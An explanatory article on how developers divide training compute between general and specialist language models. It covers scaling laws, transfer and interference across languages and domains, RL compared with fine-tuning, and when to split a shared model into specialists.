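# Generalist and specialist AI models: how compute is divided between them and what it means for AGI

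## What makes a model general or specialised, and where compute goes

A general AI model, or generalist, is a model that people train and use for many unrelated kinds of task. For example, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can each draft letters, translate, write software and explain a blood test. A specialist model is one that developers focus on a single domain through its data, training or design, whether they build it from scratch or adapt a general model. Chess engines and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are specialists.

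General and specialised models both need compute, the arithmetic operations that chips perform when a developer trains, runs or experiments with a model. A developer with limited compute can put it into one broad model, one narrow model, or several narrow models that are later combined. The choice affects how well the systems work and what they cost. It also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

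### Four places where a model can be narrow

People call a model "specialised" for different reasons. Sometimes the reason is its architecture, meaning the layout of the network and the form of its inputs and outputs. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program, is the standard example, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use it as their archetype of a specialist. Its developers designed the network to take a sequence of amino acids, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and output a set of atomic coordinates, so more data could not turn it into a translator.

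Narrow pretraining data can also specialise a model with an ordinary architecture. In 2023 BigCode, an open research collaboration, released StarCoderBase, a language model with 15.5 billion parameters. BigCode trained the model almost entirely on source code and the text programmers write alongside it, though the same network could have learned from novels or newspapers.

Developers can also specialise a model during post-training, the later stage that shapes how it behaves. OpenAI made codex-1 (2025) by further training o3, a general reasoning model, on programming tasks. Codex-1 presumably retained most of what o3 had learned.

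Finally, a tool may be narrow only in how it is used. If a laboratory sets up a general chatbot only for literature reviews, the tool is narrow but the model inside it is as general as before. Plenty of scientific work now uses general models. Biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They use language models for tasks including literature review, writing and coding.

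These ways of narrowing a model require very different amounts of compute. Narrowing a model by use takes no training compute, and the owner can undo it in an afternoon. Post-training usually takes a fraction of the compute of a full training run. A developer who wants a narrow architecture or narrow pretraining data generally has to train a model from scratch, and the resulting model can do little outside its specialty.

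The distinction between general and specialised is also unclear inside general models. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and a learned router chooses which. Goldfeder and colleagues consider such models only seemingly general, because they think the best performance comes from specialisation inside the network. The "experts" may not match anything a person would call a domain.

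### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The model's loss is its error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and adds that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

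Some developers then add continued pretraining on data from one domain. To make its Python model, StarCoder, BigCode took StarCoderBase, which had already been trained on a trillion tokens, and trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python.

Post-training, the last stage, includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers supplied by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and acting as helpful assistants. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. A formula that predicts this loss therefore does not directly predict what post-training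 will add.

Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, on synthetic data, and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. All of these can use significant compute.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

Two numbers largely fix the cost of pretraining. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. D is the number of tokens in training. Compute, C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is then roughly

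C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart of training compute, follows the usual convention of counting each multiply-and-add as two operations, so one pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, which makes 6N per training token. Running the finished model involves no adjustment, so it takes about 2N per token. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. The approximation leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text.

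Take Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs

Running Chinchilla takes 2 × 7 × 10^10 = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10^13. The model would have to process 4.2 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before running it had used as much compute as training it. Current models take far more compute to train. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations according to Our World in Data, some 1,600 times Chinchilla's figure.

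Chinchilla came out of an attempt to find the best way to split a fixed C between N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can remove that part.
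- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate that α sets.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having a finite amount of training data. It shrinks as D grows, at a rate that β sets.

The fit gave E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406, B ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the model-size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16. Doubling either model size (N) or data (D) would double the compute. Doubling N would lower the loss by about 0.018 and doubling D by about 0.029, so on this fit the next increase in compute should go to training on more data.

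To find the best split for any budget, substitute D = C/6N into the formula and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. That happens where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which is the point where a model one per cent larger and a dataset one per cent larger would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for N and D, the best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of data as C^0.55. When α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow. Practitioners remember the result as about 20 tokens per parameter.

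Chinchilla's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter is only a rough guide. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the fitted formula put the best model size at 40 billion parameters, but DeepMind built a model with 70 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted. The best ratio of data to parameters also depends on the type of model. For language models that generate text by diffusion, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's rule, with a correspondingly smaller model. The rule also minimises only the loss for a given training budget, and doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Developers often train a small model on far more data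 than the rule recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because a small model costs less to run.

The formula has a bigger limitation for deciding between breadth and focus, which is that it treats all tokens alike, with a single token count, D, and a single loss, L. A developer of a medical model would need extra terms to predict the loss on medical text and how much a billion tokens of chemistry or French poetry would change it.

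### What competes for a developer's compute

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that compute is its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Developers spend their compute budgets mainly on final training runs, experiments, and serving users.

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for less than half of R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies.

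| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. These spending estimates have wide error bars. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

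A specialist model can take up a large share of a small company's budget. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video generator, accounted for about 40 per cent of the company's spending on final training runs by Denain and Wu's median estimate, though its plausible cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. A developer that replaces one general model with five specialists may also have to pay for five sets of experiments, unless the lessons from one carry over to the others.

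Serving users takes much of what remains. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); in 2024, research had the larger share. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers, according to an estimate reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents could solve harder tasks in tests when AISI raised the limits on how much compute they could use.

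Choosing between general and specialist models means deciding how to use the next unit of compute. It could go to more pretraining for the general model, training on a billion tokens of case law, another round of reinforcement learning on software, a batch of small experiments, or longer answers for paying customers. A developer does best by moving compute to whichever use adds the most, until no further move helps. The same reasoning sets the balance between model size (N) and training data (D) in the Chinchilla formula.

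OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a change in where additional compute was most useful. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers had been using about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the article's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matched what had previously taken $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of post-training. OpenAI focused on post-training, and GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor while beating it at tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI expected this advantage to end as post-training budgets grew, and GPT-6 to need more compute again. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast.

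Calculating how to divide compute between general and specialist models is harder, because their gains are measured in different units. A slightly lower loss on web text, a more accurate protein structure prediction and a faster reply to a customer have no common scale until someone decides how much each is worth.

### Two meanings of AGI

One way to set those values is to ask which spending leads to AGI, but the answer depends on the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, sort definitions by whether they ask what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. (They also doubt that AGI is a coherent goal at all.)

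OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed another performance-based definition in 2025, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal, which they would measure by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

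Suppose a company owns a thousand excellent specialist models and a program that sends each request to the right one. If AGI means being able to do most tasks, regardless of how many networks that takes, this collection might qualify, and any additional compute should go to whichever important task it still does badly.

If AGI means the ability to learn quickly, a company with specialists for 1,000 tasks should be judged by how it handles a new one. If its engineers need two years to build another specialist, the engineers have done most of the learning. AlphaFold, for example, is superb at its task, but people had to work out how to build it. Under this definition, additional compute should go to whatever shortens the time needed to become competent at an unfamiliar task. That could well be broad pretraining, even for a developer who expects every finished system to be narrow. Goldfeder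 and colleagues want to start with generic knowledge learned from unlabelled data and end with specialists.

They argue that learning is also easier to measure, because it only has to be timed, whereas a test of what a model can do needs an ever-growing list of tasks. This argument seems incomplete, because their own definition covers tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have "utility", which they don't define. Somebody still has to list the tasks worth learning.

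## When training on several domains together helps or hurts

Adding chemistry to a medical model's training data might lower its loss on medical text, which researchers call transfer, or raise it, which they call interference. Both effects can occur in one model at once, and a developer usually sees only the net change in loss.

### Shared features and conflicting updates

Transfer occurs when something a model learns in one domain is useful in another. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced its features, the internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in every language, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question. A model that has learned a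 concept from English text presumably has less to learn about it from French. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific decoding. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it can show that languages share features but not how much of the model they share.

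Training on several domains together can cause interference because a network has to store everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters, which leaves less capacity for each domain. Two domains can also push the same parameter in opposite directions during training, which researchers call gradient conflict. The gradient measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and training uses it to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss.

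Suppose a model has only two parameters. The steps that would lower its loss fastest are

mathematics: m = (3, 1)

chat: c = (−2, 2)

Training on mathematics would raise the first parameter, and training on chat would lower it. To see whether the steps conflict overall, multiply the matching entries and add the results, which gives the dot product:

m · c = (3 × −2) + (1 × 2) = −4

A negative dot product means that a small step for chat makes the model worse at mathematics, and vice versa. If it were positive, each step would help the other domain. If it were zero, the steps would be at right angles and a small step in one domain would leave the other alone. The dot product also gives the approximate size of the improvement from any small step:

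| Step | Improvement in mathematics | Improvement in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, (3, 1) | 10 | −4 |
| Chat only, (−2, 2) | −4 | 8 |
| Both added together, (1, 3) | 6 | 4 |

Training on both domains together improves each one, but by less than training on that domain alone. Training on chat after mathematics undoes some of the improvement in mathematics. The result also depends on the size of each step. If the chat step were three times as long, the combined step would be (−3, 7), and the model would get worse at mathematics even though half its training was on mathematics.

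Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found both problems when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and chat together. The gradients often conflicted, and their sizes differed. Gradient surgery removes the conflicting part of each step. In the example, it would change the mathematics step from (3, 1) to (2, 2), which is at right angles to the chat step. Cai and colleagues applied the technique separately to each module of the network. Average scores across mathematics, chat and instruction following were 4.3 points higher than with ordinary mixing for the Llama model, and 4.5 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

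A real model has billions of parameters, which give it far more directions, so two domains can more easily use different ones. This is one reason to expect less interference in larger models.

### Which languages help each other

Researchers have measured transfer most thoroughly between languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used text in more than 400 languages and tested the models on 48.

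Their transfer score compares two models of the same size. One trains only on a target language, such as Portuguese, for d tokens. The other trains on an equal mixture of Portuguese and a source language, such as Spanish, until its loss on Portuguese is just as low. If that takes d_bi tokens in total, then

transfer score = 2 − d_bi/d

The main comparison used 2-billion-parameter models, with d set at 42 billion tokens. A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores zero, because it was trained on 42 billion tokens of Portuguese, as many as the monolingual model, and the Spanish made no difference. A model that needs 63 billion scores 0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores −0.5. A score of zero still means twice the training compute, although the resulting model covers two languages.

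Training a model on related languages together tends to help. Longpre and colleagues report positive transfer among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, between Swedish and Norwegian, and between Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five best training partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. In *ATLAS*, a summary on Google's research blog, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) suggest that English and French help so many languages because the web has so much good and varied text in them. But English interfered with Chinese, and Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language.

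At this model size, interference was more common than these examples suggest. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Transfer was also often lopsided. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much language A helps B was almost uncorrelated (−0.11) with how much B helps A. Developers therefore can't assume that Hindi helps English just because English helps Hindi.

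Most of these scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 to 90 of their 1,444 pairs, all among ten widely used languages, including Spanish–Portuguese and English–Chinese. They predicted the rest, including those for Catalan, Malay, Urdu and Pashto, from fine-tuning runs that needed less compute. The predictions fitted the measured pairs well (R² = 0.85).

A shared script probably helps because the languages have word pieces in common, so a model can reuse what it has learned about those pieces. Longpre and colleagues suspect that this matters more than similar grammar. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) offers some support for their view. It studied models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary of word pieces. For those models, adding languages in a familiar script harmed the original languages as much as adding languages in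 new scripts.

### What it costs to add languages

When a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as developers add more, researchers speak of the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share of tokens for each, and fitting an extended version of the Chinchilla formula:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D_t^β

- L is the loss on one target language, and L∞ is the part that no amount of scaling removes (E in the Chinchilla formula).
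- K is the number of languages.
- N is the number of parameters, as before.
- D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language alone.

With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, which leaves the Chinchilla formula. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, extra languages increase the loss from limited model size, an effect called interference. They also reduce the loss from limited data, because ψ is negative. This second effect is transfer, in which text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the target language. Quadrupling the number of languages, with the model size and the tokens per language unchanged, would raise the model-size term by about 16 per cent and lower the data term by about 5 per cent.

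Now suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them. The cheapest way, if the original model made the best use of its compute, is to bring each term back to its original value. For r times as many languages, that means

- multiplying the parameters by r^(φ/α), which is 1.4 when r = 4
- multiplying the tokens per language by r^(ψ/β), which is about 0.69.

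Each language now needs about 32 per cent less text, but there are four times as many languages, so total tokens rise by a factor of 2.74. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8.

The developer could instead train four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, which would take 4 times the original compute. The joint model therefore saves about 4 per cent of the training compute, and a small error in the fitted exponents could erase that saving. The joint model also needs 1.4 times as much compute per token to run, because it has 1.4 times as many parameters. Under the earlier approximations for training and running compute, the extra running compute cancels the saving once users have processed about 1.2 times as many tokens as the original model trained on.

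Joint and separate models therefore need about the same compute, and separate models need less if people use them heavily. The better argument for the joint model is that it needs less text per language. The dataset that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, and a developer can't simply buy more Swahili text. The 32 per cent figure is only a rough guide in such cases, though, because the law assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores the effect of repeating text.

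The number of languages is also a crude measure of how much a model has to learn. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always with 40 billion in English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language kept its natural share of the data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rarer languages got a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

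This seems compatible with ATLAS, in which Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training text. When languages are mixed in their natural proportions, the rarest ones contribute little text and so take up little of the model's capacity. Foroutan and colleagues also blame limited capacity, along with the poor quality of much of the text in rare languages.

They also separated interference from a simpler problem: text in one language can displace text in another. In 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40 per cent increased the loss on other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60 per cent share of English did no noticeable harm. The harm in the fixed-total runs came mostly from having less text in the other languages. A developer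 who cuts medical text to make room for chemistry could easily mistake the same effect for interference.

### Whether the penalty disappears in larger models

Training on several domains together hurts larger models less. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with monolingual models of the same size and found that the gap in loss narrowed as the models grew. In larger models, Spanish helped Portuguese slightly more and English interfered less with Chinese. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, even though the data and compute per language stayed the same, but a larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller four-language model on every benchmark. One possible reason is that larger models share more features between languages. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between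 languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Under the ATLAS law, the capacity penalty shrinks as models grow but never reaches zero. The law's published scaling factors imply that α is about 0.45, so a model ten times larger would have about a third of the penalty.

That rate is reasonable for models a few times larger than the ones in the study, but speculative for the largest current models. The largest ATLAS model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than even Chinchilla. Longpre and colleagues did test a related formula, which predicts loss from the mixture of languages, on model sizes left out of the fit. It predicted the results well (R² = 0.89), but the largest model they left out was only about twice the size of the next largest. Foroutan and colleagues say their experiments were also far below the scale of frontier models.

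*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model encodes meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 therefore takes no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows that a suitable representation can exist, but training may not find it. The same paper measured a curse of multilinguality in practice, which varied with data, compute and the method of evaluation.

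### Training on mathematics and code

Languages are a favourable case for sharing because people use them to talk about many of the same things, whereas mathematics and conversation have less in common. Researchers looked for similar effects between other kinds of data before the current interest in reasoning models. Developers put code into general pretraining data partly hoping to improve reasoning, and in 2023 Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed scaling laws for models trained on two kinds of data, such as text and images. Much of the recent evidence comes from post-training, where developers can train on one subject and test on the others.

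In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding correct answers.

| Average score (%) | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
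|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Less reasoning-heavy tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both improved mathematics but had opposite effects on some other skills. The coding score, for example, rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.9 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas, but they carried over more reliably in models trained with reinforcement learning.

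Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found a similar split in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science, logic or code. Reinforcement learning on one subject raised scores in that subject by 6.8 percentage points on average and in the others by 2.3. Supervised fine-tuning on one subject raised scores in that subject by 4.0 points but lowered them in the others by 5.1. Fine-tuning on mathematics cut the logic score from 31 to 15 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on all four subjects together improved all four, so the damage came from training on one at a time.

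Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to how each method changes the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed them over a hundred times more than reinforcement learning did, and in directions that overlapped between subjects. The changes from reinforcement learning were small and almost at right angles to each other. One reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which it was already likely to give, so its parameters don't have to change much. The method also compares several answers to the same question, reinforcing those that score above average and discouraging those below, so anything the answers all have in common cancels out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates someone else's solutions and has to learn their style as well as their mathematics.

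Some apparent transfer from reinforcement learning may be ability the model already had. Much of the gain in "other reasoning" that Huan and colleagues found comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. A pretrained model could score as low as 10.7 per cent because it doesn't answer in the required format. Without the planning test, the average gain from reinforcement learning falls from 21 points to just under 10.

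Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, give more direct evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one subject at a time, and measured its gains in percentage points on all four:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
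| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems were riddles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen plenty of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice at almost any kind of reasoning helped it use what it had learned. The model improved much less at logic and puzzles without direct training on them, and these were probably rarer in the pretraining data.

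Other results fit this explanation. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games did poorly at the games but improved at algebra by 21.8 per cent. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, scored by another model, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics. Training with automatically checked answers did less for open-ended writing. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which used models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, likewise concluded that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing knowledge in mathematics, code and science, but is more likely to build new skills in subjects that pretraining covered poorly.

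## Dividing a training budget between shared and specialised training

A developer who wants several specialists can train a single model on every domain for a while, copy it, and then train each copy on one domain. The shared model learns what every domain needs, such as grammar, so the copies don't each have to learn it from scratch. The copies then separate before the domains interfere with each other too much. The developer has to decide when to switch from training the shared model to training the copies.

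### When splitting starts to pay

Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, studied this choice at Apple. They sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 equal groups of similar documents and treated each group as a domain. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one model on D tokens from all the domains.
2. Make K copies of it, one for each domain.
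3. Train each copy on D′ tokens from its own domain.

When someone uses the finished system, a router sends each question or document to the copy whose domain it most resembles. The best plan is the one with the lowest average loss, L, for a total budget of D_T tokens:

minimise L(D, D′) subject to D + K·D′ = D_T

All the copies have the same number of parameters, so counting tokens is equivalent to counting compute.

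Suppose a developer has already trained the shared model on D tokens and can afford a small number more, δ. Spending them on the shared model changes the loss by

δ·∂L/∂D

where ∂L/∂D is the change in loss per extra shared token. Splitting gives each copy only δ/K tokens, so it changes the loss by

(δ/K)·∂L/∂D′

where ∂L/∂D′ is the change in loss when every copy gets one more token from its own domain. Setting the two equal gives the break-even point:

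K·∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′

With 16 domains, splitting the training budget among specialised copies of a model is worthwhile once a token from a copy's own domain helps that copy 16 times as much as a token of general text.

That test is less demanding than it sounds, because a sixteenth of the general text already comes from each domain. The next δ tokens contain the same amount of text from each domain whether or not the developer splits, but the shared model also trains on the other fifteen-sixteenths. Splitting therefore becomes worthwhile roughly when text from the other domains harms a model more than it helps, that is, when interference outweighs transfer.

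### A scaling law for split models

To find the best splitting point without trying them all, Seto and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula. For a model with N parameters, the loss on one domain is

L = E_0 + E_Δ + A/(D′^α1 + c·D^α2) + B/N^κ

- E_0 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large specialist with unlimited data.
- E_Δ is an extra loss that the model carries until it has specialised.
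- A/(D′^α1 + c·D^α2) is the loss from limited data. General and specialised tokens both reduce it, and c and the two exponents set how much each kind counts.
- B/N^κ is the loss from limited model size, as in the Chinchilla formula.

The new part is E_Δ:

E_Δ = E_p × 1/(1 + (N/N_s)^γ1) × 1/(1 + (D′/D_s)^γ2)

E_p is the largest possible value of the extra loss, and both fractions lie between 0 and 1. The first fraction shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as specialised training continues. N_s is the model size at which the first fraction falls to a half, D_s is the amount of specialised training at which the second does, and the γ exponents set how sharply each falls. With no specialised training, the second fraction equals 1, so a model of fixed size keeps part of the extra loss however much general text it is trained on. A larger model has less extra loss to remove, which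 is one reason to split larger models later.

Seto and colleagues fitted the law to 652 measurements from models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The fitted law predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012 (R² = 0.93).

The formula is less reliable at the moment of splitting. Seto and colleagues restricted the exponents on D′ to at most 1. With any exponent below 1, the formula gives the first specialised token an infinitely large effect, so splitting would always seem worthwhile immediately. The break-even condition therefore makes sense only for a realistic amount of additional training. However, accuracy rose sharply in the first few thousand steps after a split, so the formula has the right general shape.

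Developers with a larger budget should also keep training the shared model past the break-even point, because every copy then starts from a better model. As the budget grows, the best number of shared tokens rises, but their share of the total falls.

### Memorising phone books

Seto and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a small model of 12.9 million parameters. They generated two phone books of 80,000 entries and trained the model to memorise them. Each entry paired a random six-letter name with a random 22-digit number. They varied how many entries the two books shared.

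If the books were identical, more shared training was always better. If they had half their entries or none in common, and training was short, accuracy peaked when 20 to 40 per cent of the compute went to the shared model. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero because one small model couldn't hold both books. Some shared training helped even when the books had no entries in common, presumably because the model had to learn the format of an entry only once. With twice as much training, copies that split at the start could also memorise everything.

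The pattern was similar for real text. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on pairs of web-page groups, more shared training lowered the loss for the most similar pair and mostly raised it for the most different pair. A developer therefore needs to know how closely its domains are related before choosing a splitting point.

### What split models gained

In their main test, Seto and colleagues gave 1.3-billion-parameter models a budget of 720 billion tokens. The scaling law put the best splitting point at 340 billion, which left

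(720 − 340)/16 ≈ 24 billion tokens

for each copy. Each copy trained on about 364 billion tokens in all, half as many as a general model that spent the whole budget on mixed text. Both would have seen about 45 billion tokens from any one domain, so the copies' advantage came from skipping 356 billion tokens about other things.

The split models' perplexity was 9.33 per cent lower on average across five specialised collections of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell most for court opinions, from 5.76 to 4.85, and least for mathematics problems, from 8.14 to 7.81.

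Seto and colleagues also estimate that, at large budgets, a general model would need up to 50 times as much data to match split training. This estimate depends heavily on E_Δ. If general training can never remove that part of the loss, the data needed to match the specialists grows without limit as they improve.

They then compared models on eight question-answering benchmarks, with the same training compute for each model or set of copies, about 5.6 × 10^21 FLOPs:

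| Model | Shared tokens | Tokens per copy | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B general | 720 billion | – | 62.26 |
| 1.3B split | 340 billion | 24 billion | 64.33 |
| 2.7B general | about 350 billion | – | 64.18 |
| 2.7B split | 220 billion | about 8 billion | 65.64 |
| 6.7B general | 140 billion | – | 65.07 |

Splitting added 1.5 to 2 points, and the split 1.3-billion-parameter models matched a general model twice their size. The split 2.7-billion-parameter models beat the 6.7-billion-parameter general model by 0.6 points. That lead is fragile, because each did better on four of the eight benchmarks and the lead would shrink to 0.1 points without ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

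Splitting also has practical benefits. Training one large model requires many chips to communicate constantly, but the copies can train separately, at different times and on less specialised hardware. A hospital could also train its own copy on private records without sharing them.

### The limits of splitting

The largest models that Seto and colleagues split had 2.7 billion parameters, and there are reasons to expect smaller gains from splitting much larger ones. Their law predicts a later break-even point for larger models. The best plan gave 63 per cent of the budget to shared training at 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 47 per cent at 1.3 billion, and models with 125 million parameters did best with no shared training once they had enough data. The smaller models had also trained on far more text for their size than Chinchilla's rule recommends, about 550 tokens per parameter at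 1.3 billion. A small model trained on that much data runs short of capacity, and splitting relieves that shortage.

Gains were smaller for a mixture of experts, the architecture of many large current models. When Seto and colleagues split a model of this kind with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active for each token, average perplexity fell by 2.2 per cent. Such a model already specialises internally, so splitting it probably removes less interference.

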